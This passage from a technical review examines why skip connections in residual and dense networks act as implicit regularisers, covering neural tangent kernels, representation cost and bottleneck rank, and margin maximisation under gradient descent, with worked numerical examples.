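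The plain and residual kernels perform equally well on CIFAR-10 at five layers. Belfer and colleagues concluded that the two kernels perform similarly when each has its best depth. Because real residual networks clearly outperform plain ones, they concluded that the NTK explains only part of the difference. The SVHN results fit this conclusion less well, because the residual kernel leads by 3.9 points even at five layers. However, their table starts at five layers, and the plain kernel might do better with fewer.

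Shrinking the branches can also make some functions harder to learn. If the network has no bias terms (constants added before each ReLU) and α shrinks faster than 1/√L, the eigenvalues of all odd frequencies from 3 upwards tend to zero as depth grows. On a circle, such a kernel could learn cos 4θ, but cos 3θ would become harder to learn with depth. Adding bias terms or using α = 1/√L prevents this.

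### Training the last layer, and convolutions

The one-block limit depends on keeping the last layer fixed. Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks* that Huang and colleagues did this. Training the last layer adds a term to the kernel, the similarity of the final representations, without the factor α² that multiplies all the other terms. With 100 blocks and α = 1/100, the new term is about 1.01 for identical inputs, and the rest of the kernel adds only 0.02.

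For any α that shrinks faster than 1/√L, the kernel then tends to u as depth grows. Regression with this limiting kernel can learn only linear functions. So an infinitely deep residual network is equivalent to either one block or a linear model, depending on whether its last layer is trained.

Barzilai and colleagues therefore preferred α = 1 for convolutional networks. Extreme depth is still a problem with this choice, because the similarity of any two inputs still tends to 1, though more slowly than in a plain network. They measured the benefit with the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel table M. A larger ratio makes gradient descent slower. For a table of n inputs with 1 on the diagonal and b everywhere else, the ratio is 1 + nb/(1 − b), so with 100 inputs it is 101 for b = 0.5 and 901 for b = 0.9. Skip connections keep b lower at the same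 depth. Their proof covers the simpler kernel that describes training only the last layer, and it is about training speed, not generalisation.

Another result from Barzilai and colleagues bears more directly on regularisation. They derived lower bounds on the kernel's eigenvalues in which the constant for a residual network with L layers is, up to scale factors, the sum of the constants for plain networks with 1, 2, …, L layers. In a convolutional network, a shallower stack of layers takes input from a smaller patch of the image, so the residual kernel puts more weight on patterns that involve a few nearby pixels. They read this as theoretical support for Veit and colleagues' picture of a ResNet as an ensemble of shallower networks. Among eight-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with skip connections also relied more on the centre of their input patch.

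A preference for local patterns is a plausible implicit regulariser for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong together. But comparing lower bounds does not prove that one kernel's eigenvalues are larger than the other's, and Barzilai and colleagues did not test whether the preference lowers test error. The bounds on how fast the eigenvalues shrink with frequency are the same with and without skip connections.

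### Networks of finite width and depth

The formulas above describe infinitely wide networks. In a real network the kernel at initialisation is random, because the starting weights are random, and kernel theory is a good description only if this randomness is small. For a plain ReLU network, Hanin and Nica had shown that the variance of Θ(x, x), divided by its squared mean, is roughly

exp(CL/m) − 1

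for some constant C. If C were 1, a network with 100 layers of width 100 would have a relative variance of 1.7, and one with width 1,000 would have 0.1. Keeping the variance under control requires the width to grow in proportion to the depth. Each layer then has about L² weights, and the whole network has about L³.

Littwin, Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On Random Kernels of Residual Architectures*, derived the matching results for ResNets and DenseNets. For a ResNet, a sum of α²/(1 + α²) over the blocks replaces the depth L in the exponent. With α = 1/√L this sum stays below 1 at any depth, so a constant width is enough and the number of weights grows only in proportion to L. For a DenseNet, the bound depends on neither the depth nor the scale of the weights. A constant width is again enough, and the number of weights grows like L² because each layer takes input from all the earlier ones.

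Their theorems cover only the kernel value of an input with itself, and the DenseNets they analyse have no batch normalisation or transition layers. They tested pairs of different inputs experimentally, using 5,000 random sets of weights for networks of width 500. The relative variance of the kernel value grew exponentially with depth in plain networks and stayed roughly constant in ResNets and DenseNets, whether the two inputs were identical or different. They also ran kernel regression on 2,000 MNIST images using the random kernels of finite networks. Accuracy fell with depth for plain networks, but not for ResNets or DenseNets.

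These results are among the few theoretical results in this report that cover dense connections. They show that, at initialisation, deep ResNets and DenseNets are much closer to their infinite-width kernels than plain networks of the same size. That makes kernel theory more relevant to them, but a kernel closer to its infinite-width limit does not necessarily generalise better.

### Noisy labels and early stopping

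Lai, Yu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* that the test error of a wide enough ReLU residual network stays within any chosen distance of that of kernel regression. They did this by showing that the kernel stays close to its limit for all pairs of inputs at once and throughout training. Tirer and colleagues' proof that the kernel stays constant required a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, and covered only one pair of inputs at a time.

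They considered n training examples whose labels are the values of an unknown function plus random noise. If the function belongs to the kernel's set and training stops at the right time, the error beyond the unavoidable noise shrinks like

n^(−d/(2d−1)),

where d is the number of input dimensions. For large d this is close to 1/√n, so 100 times more data cuts the error about tenfold. No method can guarantee a faster rate for every function in the set. If training continues until the network fits the noisy labels exactly, however, it generalises poorly.

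Neither half of this result favours skip connections. The achievable rate depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues shrink, and Belfer and colleagues showed that they shrink equally fast for plain and residual kernels at any fixed depth. The plain kernel can therefore reach the same rate, and a skip connection can improve only the constant in front. Early stopping is also an explicit regulariser, because it deliberately limits fitting. In the theory, a wide residual network needs such a regulariser on noisy data, but the puzzle is that real ResNets often do well with little explicit regularisation. Lai and colleagues acknowledged that their result conflicts with the "benign overfitting" others have observed, in which networks fit noisy data and still predict well, and they investigated whether the signal-to-noise ratio could resolve the conflict.

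### How real ResNets differ

Real ResNets gain from depth in a way that these kernels do not. In He and colleagues' experiments, the 110-layer ResNet had a clearly lower test error on CIFAR-10 than the 20-layer one. In Huang and colleagues' limit, infinitely many blocks are equivalent to one, and they acknowledge that this leaves a significant gap between the theory and practical networks. A network with a constant kernel also cannot adapt its features to the data, and Tirer and colleagues note that kernel regression of this kind has not been shown to match powerful deep networks.

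The assumption of a constant kernel can be tested in practical networks. If the theory applied, the kernel should change less during training as the network gets wider. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) found that in Wide ResNets, which have more channels per layer than standard ResNets, the kernel instead changed more as width grew. The paper traced this reversal to the combination of skip connections and batch normalisation.

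This is consistent with the results of Littwin and colleagues, which describe networks before training and without batch normalisation. A ResNet's kernel can start close to its infinite-width limit and still move away from it during training.

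## Which functions can a residual network represent with small weights?

Kernel theory covers training in which the weights barely move from their starting values. Another line of theory studies how large the weights must be for a network to compute a given function, regardless of how the network is trained. This theory still applies when features change during training, but it describes the solutions with the smallest weights, which training may not reach.

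### Representation cost

The representation cost of a function f is the smallest sum of squared weights with which an architecture can compute it:

R(f) = min ‖θ‖², over all weights θ for which the network computes f.

A network that multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b, can compute 6x with a = 6 and b = 1, where the squared weights sum to 37, or with a = b = √6, where they sum to 12. No other pair gives a smaller sum, so the representation cost of 6x is 12.

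*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) shows that minimising the loss plus a weight decay term λ‖θ‖² over weights is the same as minimising the loss plus λR(f) over functions, where R(f) is the smallest ‖θ‖² among weights that compute f. Weight decay therefore penalises functions that need large weights, and the architecture determines which functions those are. R(f) also matters without weight decay for losses such as cross-entropy, under which training tends towards a large margin relative to the size of the weights.

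For a plain linear network with L layers, the cost has a simple formula. A matrix A has singular values s₁, s₂, …, which are the factors by which it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank of A. The cost is

R(A) = L(s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …).

With two layers, this is twice the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every non-zero singular value s, so this total divided by L approaches the rank.

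Suppose the training data fix the diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix at 3 and contain no information about the other two. Setting these to 0 gives singular values (3, 3), and setting them to 3 gives (6, 0). A two-layer linear network needs a sum of squared weights of at least 12 to represent either matrix, so weight decay favours neither. With 20 layers, the minimum is 44.6 for the first matrix and 23.9 for the second, so weight decay strongly favours the second, which has rank 1. This is a good guess only if the true matrix has low rank.

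### Bottleneck rank in plain networks

Jacot found a similar preference in deep plain ReLU networks, using a notion of rank that also works for nonlinear functions. The bottleneck rank of f is the smallest k for which f(x) = g(h(x)), where h outputs k numbers and both g and h are piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, like the functions ReLU networks compute. A function that depends only on the average brightness of a photograph has bottleneck rank 1, however complicated its response to brightness is.

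The Jacobian rank is the largest rank that the function's matrix of derivatives has at any input. It is never larger than the bottleneck rank, but it can be smaller. For example, a function that moves every point of a square picture frame to the nearest point on the frame's inner edge has Jacobian rank 1, because near any given point the output varies along a line at most. But the inner edge is a closed loop, and no continuous function can give every point on a loop a different number. A single number therefore cannot identify the output point, and the bottleneck rank is 2.

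Jacot proved that for any such function on a bounded set of inputs,

Jacobian rank ≤ limit of R(f)/L as L → ∞ ≤ bottleneck rank.

The upper bound comes from building a network in three parts. The first few layers compute h, the last few compute g, and the layers in between copy k numbers forward. The sum of squared weights in the first and last parts does not grow with depth. In a plain network, each copying layer has a weight matrix with k ones, which adds k to the sum. In a very deep network, the copying layers account for nearly all of the sum, so the average per layer approaches k. Jacot conjectured that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

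This preference for low rank can be too strong. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set. It can project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, then map that line to a curve through the required outputs. At very large depths, the fit with the smallest weights therefore has a rank of approximately 1, even if the true function's rank is higher. Jacot argues that a range of intermediate depths recovers the true rank, and that this range grows with the number of training examples.

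### Why free copying does not remove the preference

The argument for plain networks fails for residual networks because a residual block with zero weights copies its input. A stack of these blocks can pass on 100 numbers unchanged with all its weights at zero, although this function has bottleneck rank 100.

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, points out that real ResNets also have a matrix Wₑ that maps the input into the hidden state and a matrix Wᵤ that maps the final hidden state to the output. Weight decay applies to these matrices too. The paper analyses linear residual networks with two matrices in each block:

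f(x) = Wᵤ(I + B_L A_L)…(I + B₁A₁)Wₑx.

The penalty is half the sum of the squared weights in Wₑ, Wᵤ and the blocks, with the block terms multiplied by λ. Ordinary weight decay, with the same strength for every matrix, corresponds to λ = 1.

Take a network that only needs to multiply one number by s. The blocks can amplify the signal by some factor eᵗ, which leaves a factor of s·e⁻ᵗ for the two outer matrices. If these share the work equally, they cost s·e⁻ᵗ. Each of the L blocks multiplies the signal by about 1 + t/L, using two weights of size √(t/L), so together the blocks cost λt. The total cost is

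s·e⁻ᵗ + λt.

This is smallest at t = ln(s/λ) if s is larger than λ, and at t = 0 otherwise. In the limit of infinite depth, a singular value s therefore costs

- s, if s ≤ λ
- λ(1 + ln(s/λ)), if s > λ.

Copying 100 numbers from input to output now has a cost of 100 at λ = 1. For s above λ, the cost grows only logarithmically, so one large singular value has a lower cost than two of half the size. The table applies the formula to the two ways of filling in the 2×2 matrix.

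| λ | Cost of (3,3) | Cost of (6,0) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.20 | 2.79 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.134 | 0.074 | 1.81 |

When λ is larger than every singular value, the cost is the nuclear norm, which is the same for both matrices. As λ tends to zero, the cost divided by λ ln(1/λ) tends to the rank, so the ratio of the two matrices' costs tends to 2. These results are for infinite depth, but ten blocks come close. With ten blocks and λ = 1, the costs are 4.31 and 2.95.

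The same ratio is 1.87 for the 20-layer plain network and approaches 2 as it gets deeper. With ordinary weight decay, the residual network's ratio stays at 1.50 even with infinitely many blocks. By this measure, skip connections weaken the preference for low rank that depth creates. This may help when the true function has rank above 1, because the preference for low rank in very deep plain networks is then too strong.

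For a general matrix, Boix-Adsera proved that the cost is the sum of the costs of its singular values. The proof first constructs a solution that gives each singular value its own coordinate of the hidden state and uses the one-number solution on each. It then shows that no other arrangement has a lower cost, using an inequality that Gelfand and Naimark proved in 1950. When a matrix A multiplies a matrix B, each singular value of B changes by some factor, and the product of any k of these factors is at most the product of A's k largest singular values. A layer therefore cannot amplify several directions at once without having a large singular value for each, and weight decay penalises all of them.

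### Residual networks with ReLUs

The result carries over to ReLU networks in a weaker form. For two-layer blocks, Boix-Adsera proved that

Jacobian rank ≤ cost / (λ ln(1/λ)) ≤ bottleneck rank,

when first the depth tends to infinity and then λ tends to zero. For the lower bound, each ReLU either passes or blocks its signal at a given input, so near that input the network acts like a linear residual network, and the linear formula applies to its Jacobian. The upper bound uses a network whose outer matrices have weights of size √λ, which makes them cheap but shrinks the signal by a factor of λ overall. The first blocks compute h, the last blocks compute g, and the blocks in between amplify k numbers by 1/λ to compensate. This amplification costs kλ ln(1/λ), which dominates the total. So a plain network mainly pays for copying the k numbers, while a residual network mainly pays for amplifying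 them.

The theorem assumes that the network is wide enough for the function in question and that weight decay does not apply to the biases. The limit of very small λ is also far from normal practice, because weight decay is then much weaker on the blocks than on the outer matrices. However, large outputs have a similar effect, because only the ratio s/λ matters for comparing functions. Making all the target outputs 100 times larger is equivalent to dividing λ by 100.

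Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, reached the same conclusion about large outputs from another direction. They studied leaky ResNets, in which the skip path loses part of the signal at every layer. With L equal steps, a layer computes

xₗ = (1 − D/L)xₗ₋₁ + (1/L)Wₗσ(xₗ₋₁).

Setting D = 0 gives an ordinary ResNet, and setting D = L removes the skip path. D is called the effective depth because it plays the role that the number of layers plays in a plain network. To hold a representation steady, the weights must replace what leaks away, which typically takes a squared weight norm about equal to the representation's dimension. Changing the representation quickly also takes larger weights. When D is large, the solution with the smallest weight norm moves rapidly from the input to a low-dimensional representation, stays there for most of the layers, and then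 moves rapidly to the output.

They tested this on a function that maps 20 numbers to 5 and then back to 20. Leaky networks with 50 layers, trained with weight decay, had a bottleneck of the correct dimension, 5. Across their experiments, the number of dimensions kept could vary by one or two, probably because the loss has several local minima.

Without biases, an ordinary ResNet's outputs are e^D times those of a leaky ResNet with the same weights. An ordinary ResNet whose outputs are about 20 times as large corresponds to a leaky one with D = 3. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as correct outputs grow, so Jacot and Kaiser suggest that a ResNet's effective depth slowly increases during training. If they are right, the preference for low rank should also strengthen late in training.

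### When the blocks cost almost nothing

These results depend on the number of matrices in each block. To multiply a number by e² (about 7.4), each of L one-layer blocks needs a weight of about 2/L. The squared weights add up to 4/L, which is 0.4 for 10 blocks and 0.004 for 1,000. With two-layer blocks, each of the two weights must be about √(2/L), and the squares add up to 4 at any depth. For one-layer blocks, Boix-Adsera therefore multiplied the penalty by L so that it would not vanish as L grows.

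*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) studies a case where the total weight penalty of the residual blocks vanishes as depth grows. Neural collapse is a pattern that often appears late in classifier training, in which the final hidden representations of all training examples in a class converge to a single point and the points for different classes spread as far apart as possible. Súkeník and colleagues proved that for ResNets and transformers with one-layer blocks, layer normalisation (which rescales each example's hidden state) and constant weight decay, the best solutions approach collapse as depth grows. Their construction moves one training example at a time along a smooth path to its ideal position. With more layers, each step gets smaller and the total weight penalty of the blocks tends to zero. They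 note that plain networks lack this property.

For two-layer blocks, the proof requires weight decay on the blocks to weaken with depth. With constant weight decay, Súkeník and colleagues gave a dataset on which the best solutions never collapse, and they left the general case open. The open case is the more relevant one because the ResNets of Kaiming He and colleagues have two or three layers per branch. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, with 2 to 34 blocks, deeper networks trained by gradient descent came closer to collapse.

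A ResNet's ability to fit its training data with small weights is weak evidence that it will generalise. The proof requires equally many training examples in each class and no two identical inputs, but the labels need not be related to the inputs. It therefore also covers randomly labelled data, where no network can predict the labels of new examples better than chance. If the blocks can fit any labels with a sum of squared weights close to zero, we cannot use that sum to tell a sensible fit from a senseless one.

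*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) proposes a measure of size for ResNets that is roughly the sum of the absolute weights, each multiplied by how strongly it affects the output. If this sum is R, pruning can reduce the network to about R²/ε² connections while changing its output by no more than ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 10,000 connections would be enough, however large the original network was. The paper proves that minimising a stricter version of this measure finds a function that a logic circuit can compute with at most about the square of the smallest possible number of components. It does not prove that training minimises the measure, which differs from the one that weight decay penalises.

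### Does training reach the cheapest solutions?

Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, study two-layer ReLU networks that classify single numbers, with and without a skip connection a₀x + b₀ from input to output whose weights are unpenalised. They distinguish the connection's effect on which classifiers have minimal norm from its effect on the search for them. Adding the connection leaves the minimal-norm classifiers unchanged.

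In one example, the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 have labels 1, −1, 1 and −1. The function with the smallest weight penalty passes through all four points with slopes −2, 1 and −2. Its slope changes by 3 at two places, and its penalty is the sum of these changes, 6. Without a skip connection, training can also stop at solutions with penalties of 7 or 11, which have unnecessary bends outside the middle region. No small change to the weights improves these solutions to first order. With a skip connection, every such stopping point has the minimum penalty of 6. In this setting, the skip connection makes the preferred solution easier to reach without changing which solution is preferred. The skip connection here has learned weights, whereas a ResNet's is normally a fixed copy, so the result may not extend to residual blocks.

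Training without weight decay is harder to analyse because researchers dispute whether it minimises any norm. Residual networks do not favour low rank at initialisation. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) measured how many directions of the input still affect the output of untrained networks with 48 blocks. This number collapsed with depth in networks without skip connections. It fell much more slowly in networks with them, and barely fell when the branch scale was 1/√L. Everett's result does not conflict with Boix-Adsera's, which concerns the smallest-norm trained networks. Together, they imply that a residual network has to lose rank during training to reach the smallest-norm solution.

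Gradient descent alone need not remove that rank. In the 2×2 example at the start, the residual and plain models fit the data equally well, but the residual model's final matrix has singular values 2 and 1, while the plain model's has 2 and 0. By Boix-Adsera's formula with λ = 1, the penalty is 2.69 for the residual model's matrix and 1.69 for the plain model's, so gradient descent led the residual model to the matrix with the higher penalty.

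### Linear residual networks

Linear residual networks are simple enough to show when gradient descent finds a solution with small weights. Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, considered the product (I + A_L)…(I + A₁), trained to match a target matrix R with a positive determinant. They proved that if the network is deep enough, an exact solution exists in which no block stretches any vector by more than

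(4π + 3γ)/L,

where γ is the larger of |ln s| for the largest and smallest singular values s of R. If R doubles every vector, γ is 0.69, and with 100 blocks the bound is about 0.15.

Hardt and Ma also proved that if every Aᵢ stretches vectors by a factor of less than 1, the gradient is zero only at a global minimum. The gradient for one block is the error matrix multiplied by the data's covariance matrix and by the matrices I + Aᵢ of all the other blocks. An Aᵢ this small cannot cancel the identity, so multiplying by the I + Aᵢ matrices cannot turn a non-zero error into a zero gradient. In a plain network with three or more layers and all weights at zero, every gradient is zero and training never starts. The guarantee holds only while the weights stay small, and they did not prove that gradient descent keeps them small.

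Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, analysed gradient descent starting with every layer equal to the identity. Gradient descent converges quickly if the target is close enough to the identity, or is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues. If a symmetric target has a negative eigenvalue −c and the number of layers is even, the loss never falls below c²/2.

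Gradient descent can fail to find a function that a residual network can represent with small weights. One example is a half-turn of the plane, which maps (1,0) to (−1,0) and (0,1) to (0,−1). A network with 100 layers can represent it by turning the plane 1.8° at each layer. But gradient descent starting from the identity gives every layer the same update, and for a symmetric target like this one it never introduces rotation. Every layer therefore multiplies the plane by the same real number z. The half-turn would need z¹⁰⁰ = −1, which is impossible, so the closest the network can get is to shrink everything to zero.

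Bartlett and colleagues showed that a penalty pulling each layer towards the identity does not help gradient descent find the solution made of small rotations, even though that solution has a low penalty. Random starting weights would break the symmetry, but if they are very close to the identity, gradient descent takes very long to reach a good solution.

Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, studied linear networks with a single output, starting each layer at the identity plus Gaussian noise scaled by 1/√L. If the starting loss is low enough, gradient flow converges with high probability, and training changes each layer only by an amount proportional to 1/L. The layers therefore stay close to the identity and do not become low-rank.

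The sharpness of a solution is the largest curvature of the loss there, and its minimum over all solutions grows in proportion to depth. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the target weights have length 1, the sharpness of a 100-layer network is at least 200, so gradient descent cannot settle at a solution with a step size above 2/200 = 0.01. Gradient flow from the residual starting point ends at a solution whose sharpness is at most a constant times the minimum. The constant depends on the scale of the starting noise and on how unevenly the data vary in different directions, but not on the width or depth.

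This looks like the link between skip connections and flat minima that Li and colleagues suggested, but it does not show that the skip connections are responsible. Marion and Chizat proved a similar bound for plain linear networks that start with very small weights, whose layers end up close to rank 1. Both sharpness results require more training examples than input dimensions, and in that case every solution with the lowest loss computes the same function, so all have the same test error. Marion and Chizat left the case with fewer examples, where flatness could separate good solutions from bad ones, to future work.

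## Which solution does gradient descent approach late in training?

With a squared loss, training can finish when the network hits its targets. The usual classification losses never reach zero. Take two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a network that predicts the sign of its output f(x), and the exponential loss

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

Under the exponential loss, an output of 5 with the correct sign gives a loss of e⁻⁵, about 0.007, and an output of 10 gives about 0.00005. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger outputs always lower the loss, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights. The same happens with cross-entropy. The direction of the weight vector, θ/‖θ‖, can still settle, and theorists worked out which direction it approaches for many plain networks several years before they did so for residual ones.

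### Margins in plain networks

A network with weights θ is homogeneous if f(aθ; x) = aᴹ f(θ; x) for every a > 0 and some fixed M. The two-weight network w₂w₁x has M = 2, because doubling both weights multiplies the output by 4. A plain ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms has M = L, because each layer contributes one factor of a.

The margin of a training example is y·f(x), which is positive when the network classifies it correctly. Scaling up the weights inflates every margin without changing any prediction, so theorists use the normalised margin,

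γ(θ) = minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ) / ‖θ‖ᴹ.

For the network w₂w₁x with one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, the weights (2,2) and (20,20) give outputs of 4 and 400 but the same normalised margin, 0.5. The weights (4,1) also give an output of 4, but their normalised margin is only 4/17, or about 0.24.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow on homogeneous networks. They assumed that the data are separable, meaning that training eventually reaches a loss low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls. The loss tends to zero roughly like 1/t, where t is training time, and the weight norm grows only like (log t)^(1/M), where M is the network's degree of homogeneity.

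Their proof splits each movement of the weights into a part that lengthens the weight vector and a part that turns it. In a homogeneous network the gradient obeys ∇f·θ = M·f, so the outputs alone determine how fast the vector lengthens. With that speed known, Lyu and Li could show that any turning raises the smoothed margin, which replaces the smallest margin by log(1/Σᵢ exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))). For two examples with margins 5 and 6, this gives 4.69. The normalised margin cannot rise for ever, and they proved that any direction the weights approach is a stationary point of the problem

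minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

So even without weight decay, training tends towards weights that are small for the margin they achieve. The theorem guarantees only a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, where no small change improves the objective to first order. Vardi points out that such a point may not even be a local optimum.

For smooth networks, Lyu and Li also showed that the limit is the largest-margin classifier for the NTK computed at the limiting direction. This kernel depends on what the network has learned, unlike the kernel of a very wide network.

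The margin grows very slowly in practice. Lyu and Li trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with a constant learning rate, and the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012. By then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent.

### Why a skip connection breaks homogeneity

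Adding a skip connection around the first weight turns the two-weight network into

f(x) = w₂(1 + w₁)x.

The table gives its output at x = 1 when both weights equal r.

| r | Plain network, r² | Residual network, r² + r | Share of the output from the skip path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 33% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1% |

Increasing r from 1 to 2 multiplies the residual output by 3, while increasing it from 100 to 200 multiplies the output by 3.98, so no single M fits both. The relation used in the proof also fails because ∇f·θ is now 2f − w₂x, so the outputs alone no longer determine how fast the norm of the weights grows. Lyu and Li's theorem therefore does not apply to ResNets. In 2022, Vardi wrote that the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks such as ResNets was "currently not well-understood".

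### Two partial answers

One approach treats the network as a sum of homogeneous parts with different degrees. To output 1 at x = 1, the one-weight model wx needs a squared weight norm of 1, and the two-weight model w₂w₁x needs at least 2. To output 10,000, the first needs 100 million and the second only 20,000. Large outputs therefore require a much smaller norm in the deeper model.

Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019) proved the general version for an ensemble of plain networks of different depths whose outputs are added, in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*. As the allowed weight norm grows, the lowest-loss weights stop using the shallowest network if the others can separate the data without it. Nacson and colleagues conjectured that the next-shallowest network would be dropped next, and so on.

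If a ResNet behaved like this ensemble, the first paths to lose influence would be the short ones, which carried almost all the gradient in Veit and colleagues' experiments. But a ResNet's paths share weights, while the networks in the ensemble do not, and Nacson and colleagues left ResNets to future work. Their theorem also describes the weights with the lowest loss at each norm, which gradient descent might not find.

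The other approach lets different weights scale at different rates. In w₂(1 + w₁)x, multiplying w₂ by a and leaving w₁ fixed multiplies the output by a. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call networks with such a scaling rule quasi-homogeneous. The class includes most networks with biases, skip connections and normalisation layers. They proved that gradient flow approaches a stationary point of a margin problem that minimises the norm of only the weights with the highest scaling rate, which in the two-weight residual network would be w₂.

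This preference can make a classifier less robust. Kunin and colleagues considered a linear classifier in which some coefficients are single weights and others are products of several weights. The limiting norm includes only the single weights. Suppose the training data fill two balls of radius 0.51, centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 1 and the part of μ corresponding to the product coefficients has length 0.5. The ordinary largest-margin boundary is then 0.49 away from the balls, but the boundary favoured by the quasi-homogeneous model is only 0.15 away, so much smaller disturbances can push an example across it.

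The theorem also requires the rescaled weights to converge, and the two-weight residual network violates this condition. Gradient flow on one example keeps (1 + w₁)² − w₂² constant, so w₁ grows without limit along with w₂. The rescaling divides out the growth of w₂ but not that of w₁, which still diverges. Kunin and colleagues' result therefore fits a residual network without normalisation less well than it fits networks whose normalisation layers remove the effect of scaling the earlier weights.

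### Networks that are almost homogeneous

In the table, the residual network looks more and more like the plain one as the weights grow. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, built a general theory on this observation. They call a network near-M-homogeneous if

|∇f·θ − M·f| ≤ p′(‖θ‖),

where p is a polynomial of degree at most M, and if the output and its gradient grow no faster than a homogeneous network's would. The error in Lyu and Li's relation can then grow at most like ‖θ‖ᴹ⁻¹, while the output can grow like ‖θ‖ᴹ. In the two-weight example with x = 1, the error is |w₂|, which is at most ‖θ‖, so the network is near-2-homogeneous.

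Each type of layer has a degree in its weights and a degree in its input, and simple rules combine these degrees across layers. A linear layer has degree 1 in both. A skip connection has degree 0 in the weights and 1 in the input, and when it is added to a branch, the sum takes the larger degree. By these rules, a 50-layer ResNet without batch normalisation is near-50-homogeneous. Cai and colleagues list the standard ResNets from 18 to 152 layers and DenseNets from 121 to 264 layers as covered by their analysis, all without batch normalisation.

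They also need a stricter version of separability. From p they construct a polynomial P of degree at most M − 1, which bounds the part of the output that departs from exact homogeneity. At some time in training the loss must satisfy

J(θ) < exp(−P(‖θ‖)) / n.

For a homogeneous network, P is zero and the condition reduces to the ordinary one. In the two-weight example, P(‖θ‖) = ‖θ‖, so with one training example the output must exceed the weight norm. When both weights are 0.3, the output is 0.39 and the norm is 0.42, so the network classifies the example correctly but does not meet the condition. It does meet the condition when both weights are 1, since the output is then 2 and the norm is 1.41.

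Under these assumptions, Cai and colleagues proved three theorems about gradient flow:

- A modified normalised margin, which subtracts P(‖θ‖) to allow for the error, keeps increasing. The loss and the weight norm change at the same rates as in a homogeneous network.
- The direction of the weights converges to a single limit.
- The limiting direction is a stationary point of the margin problem for the network's homogenisation, f_H(θ; x) = lim f(rθ; x)/rᴹ as r → ∞, which keeps only the part of the output that grows fastest.

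Similar results hold for gradient descent with any fixed step size if the network is twice differentiable and the loss has fallen far enough for that step size.

The third theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU ResNets, because it requires a smooth network whose gradient also approaches a homogeneous limit, and ReLU networks are not smooth. Cai and colleagues show that f_H must then be smooth as well. This also rules out GELU, a smooth activation that approaches ReLU for large inputs, because the homogenisation of a GELU network is a ReLU network. The theorem does cover linear residual networks and some with smoother activations, such as the square of a ReLU. For ordinary ReLU ResNets, the first two theorems show that the margin improves and the direction converges, but the third does not identify the limit.

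### The skip connection disappears from the limit

Take the block x + φ(Wx), where φ is a ReLU. Cai and colleagues' composition theorem says that the homogenisation of a network is the composition of the homogenisations of its blocks. For one block, multiply the weights by r₁ and the input by r₂, then divide by the expected growth r₁r₂:

[r₂x + φ(r₁r₂Wx)] / (r₁r₂) = x/r₁ + φ(Wx).

As r₁ grows, the first term vanishes and leaves φ(Wx), a plain layer. The homogenisation of a network built from such blocks is therefore the plain network with the same weights. This follows from their theorem, although they did not set out to prove it. So where the third theorem applies, a residual network has the same limiting margin problem as the corresponding plain network.

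By the same calculation, a DenseNet layer's latest input grows faster than its earlier ones because it has passed through one more weight matrix, and the older features vanish by comparison. With a growth rate of 12, each layer in the limit depends only on the 12 channels from the layer before it. The homogenisation of a dense block is therefore a plain network 12 channels wide, without the feature reuse that Huang and colleagues considered the main advantage of the design.

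The strong separability condition already requires something close to this state. It requires every margin to exceed P(‖θ‖), and the outputs of f and f_H differ by at most P(‖θ‖), so f_H, the network with all its skip connections deleted, must also classify every training example correctly. An ordinary trained ResNet is unlikely to meet this requirement, since the deep blocks De and Smith studied start out with nearly all their signal on the skip path.

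Cai and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist whenever f_H can separate the data, because scaling up weights that do so is enough. Their proof that training reaches such weights covers only a small two-layer network with skip connections, trained from zero weights on linearly separable data in which every example has a mirror image with the opposite label.

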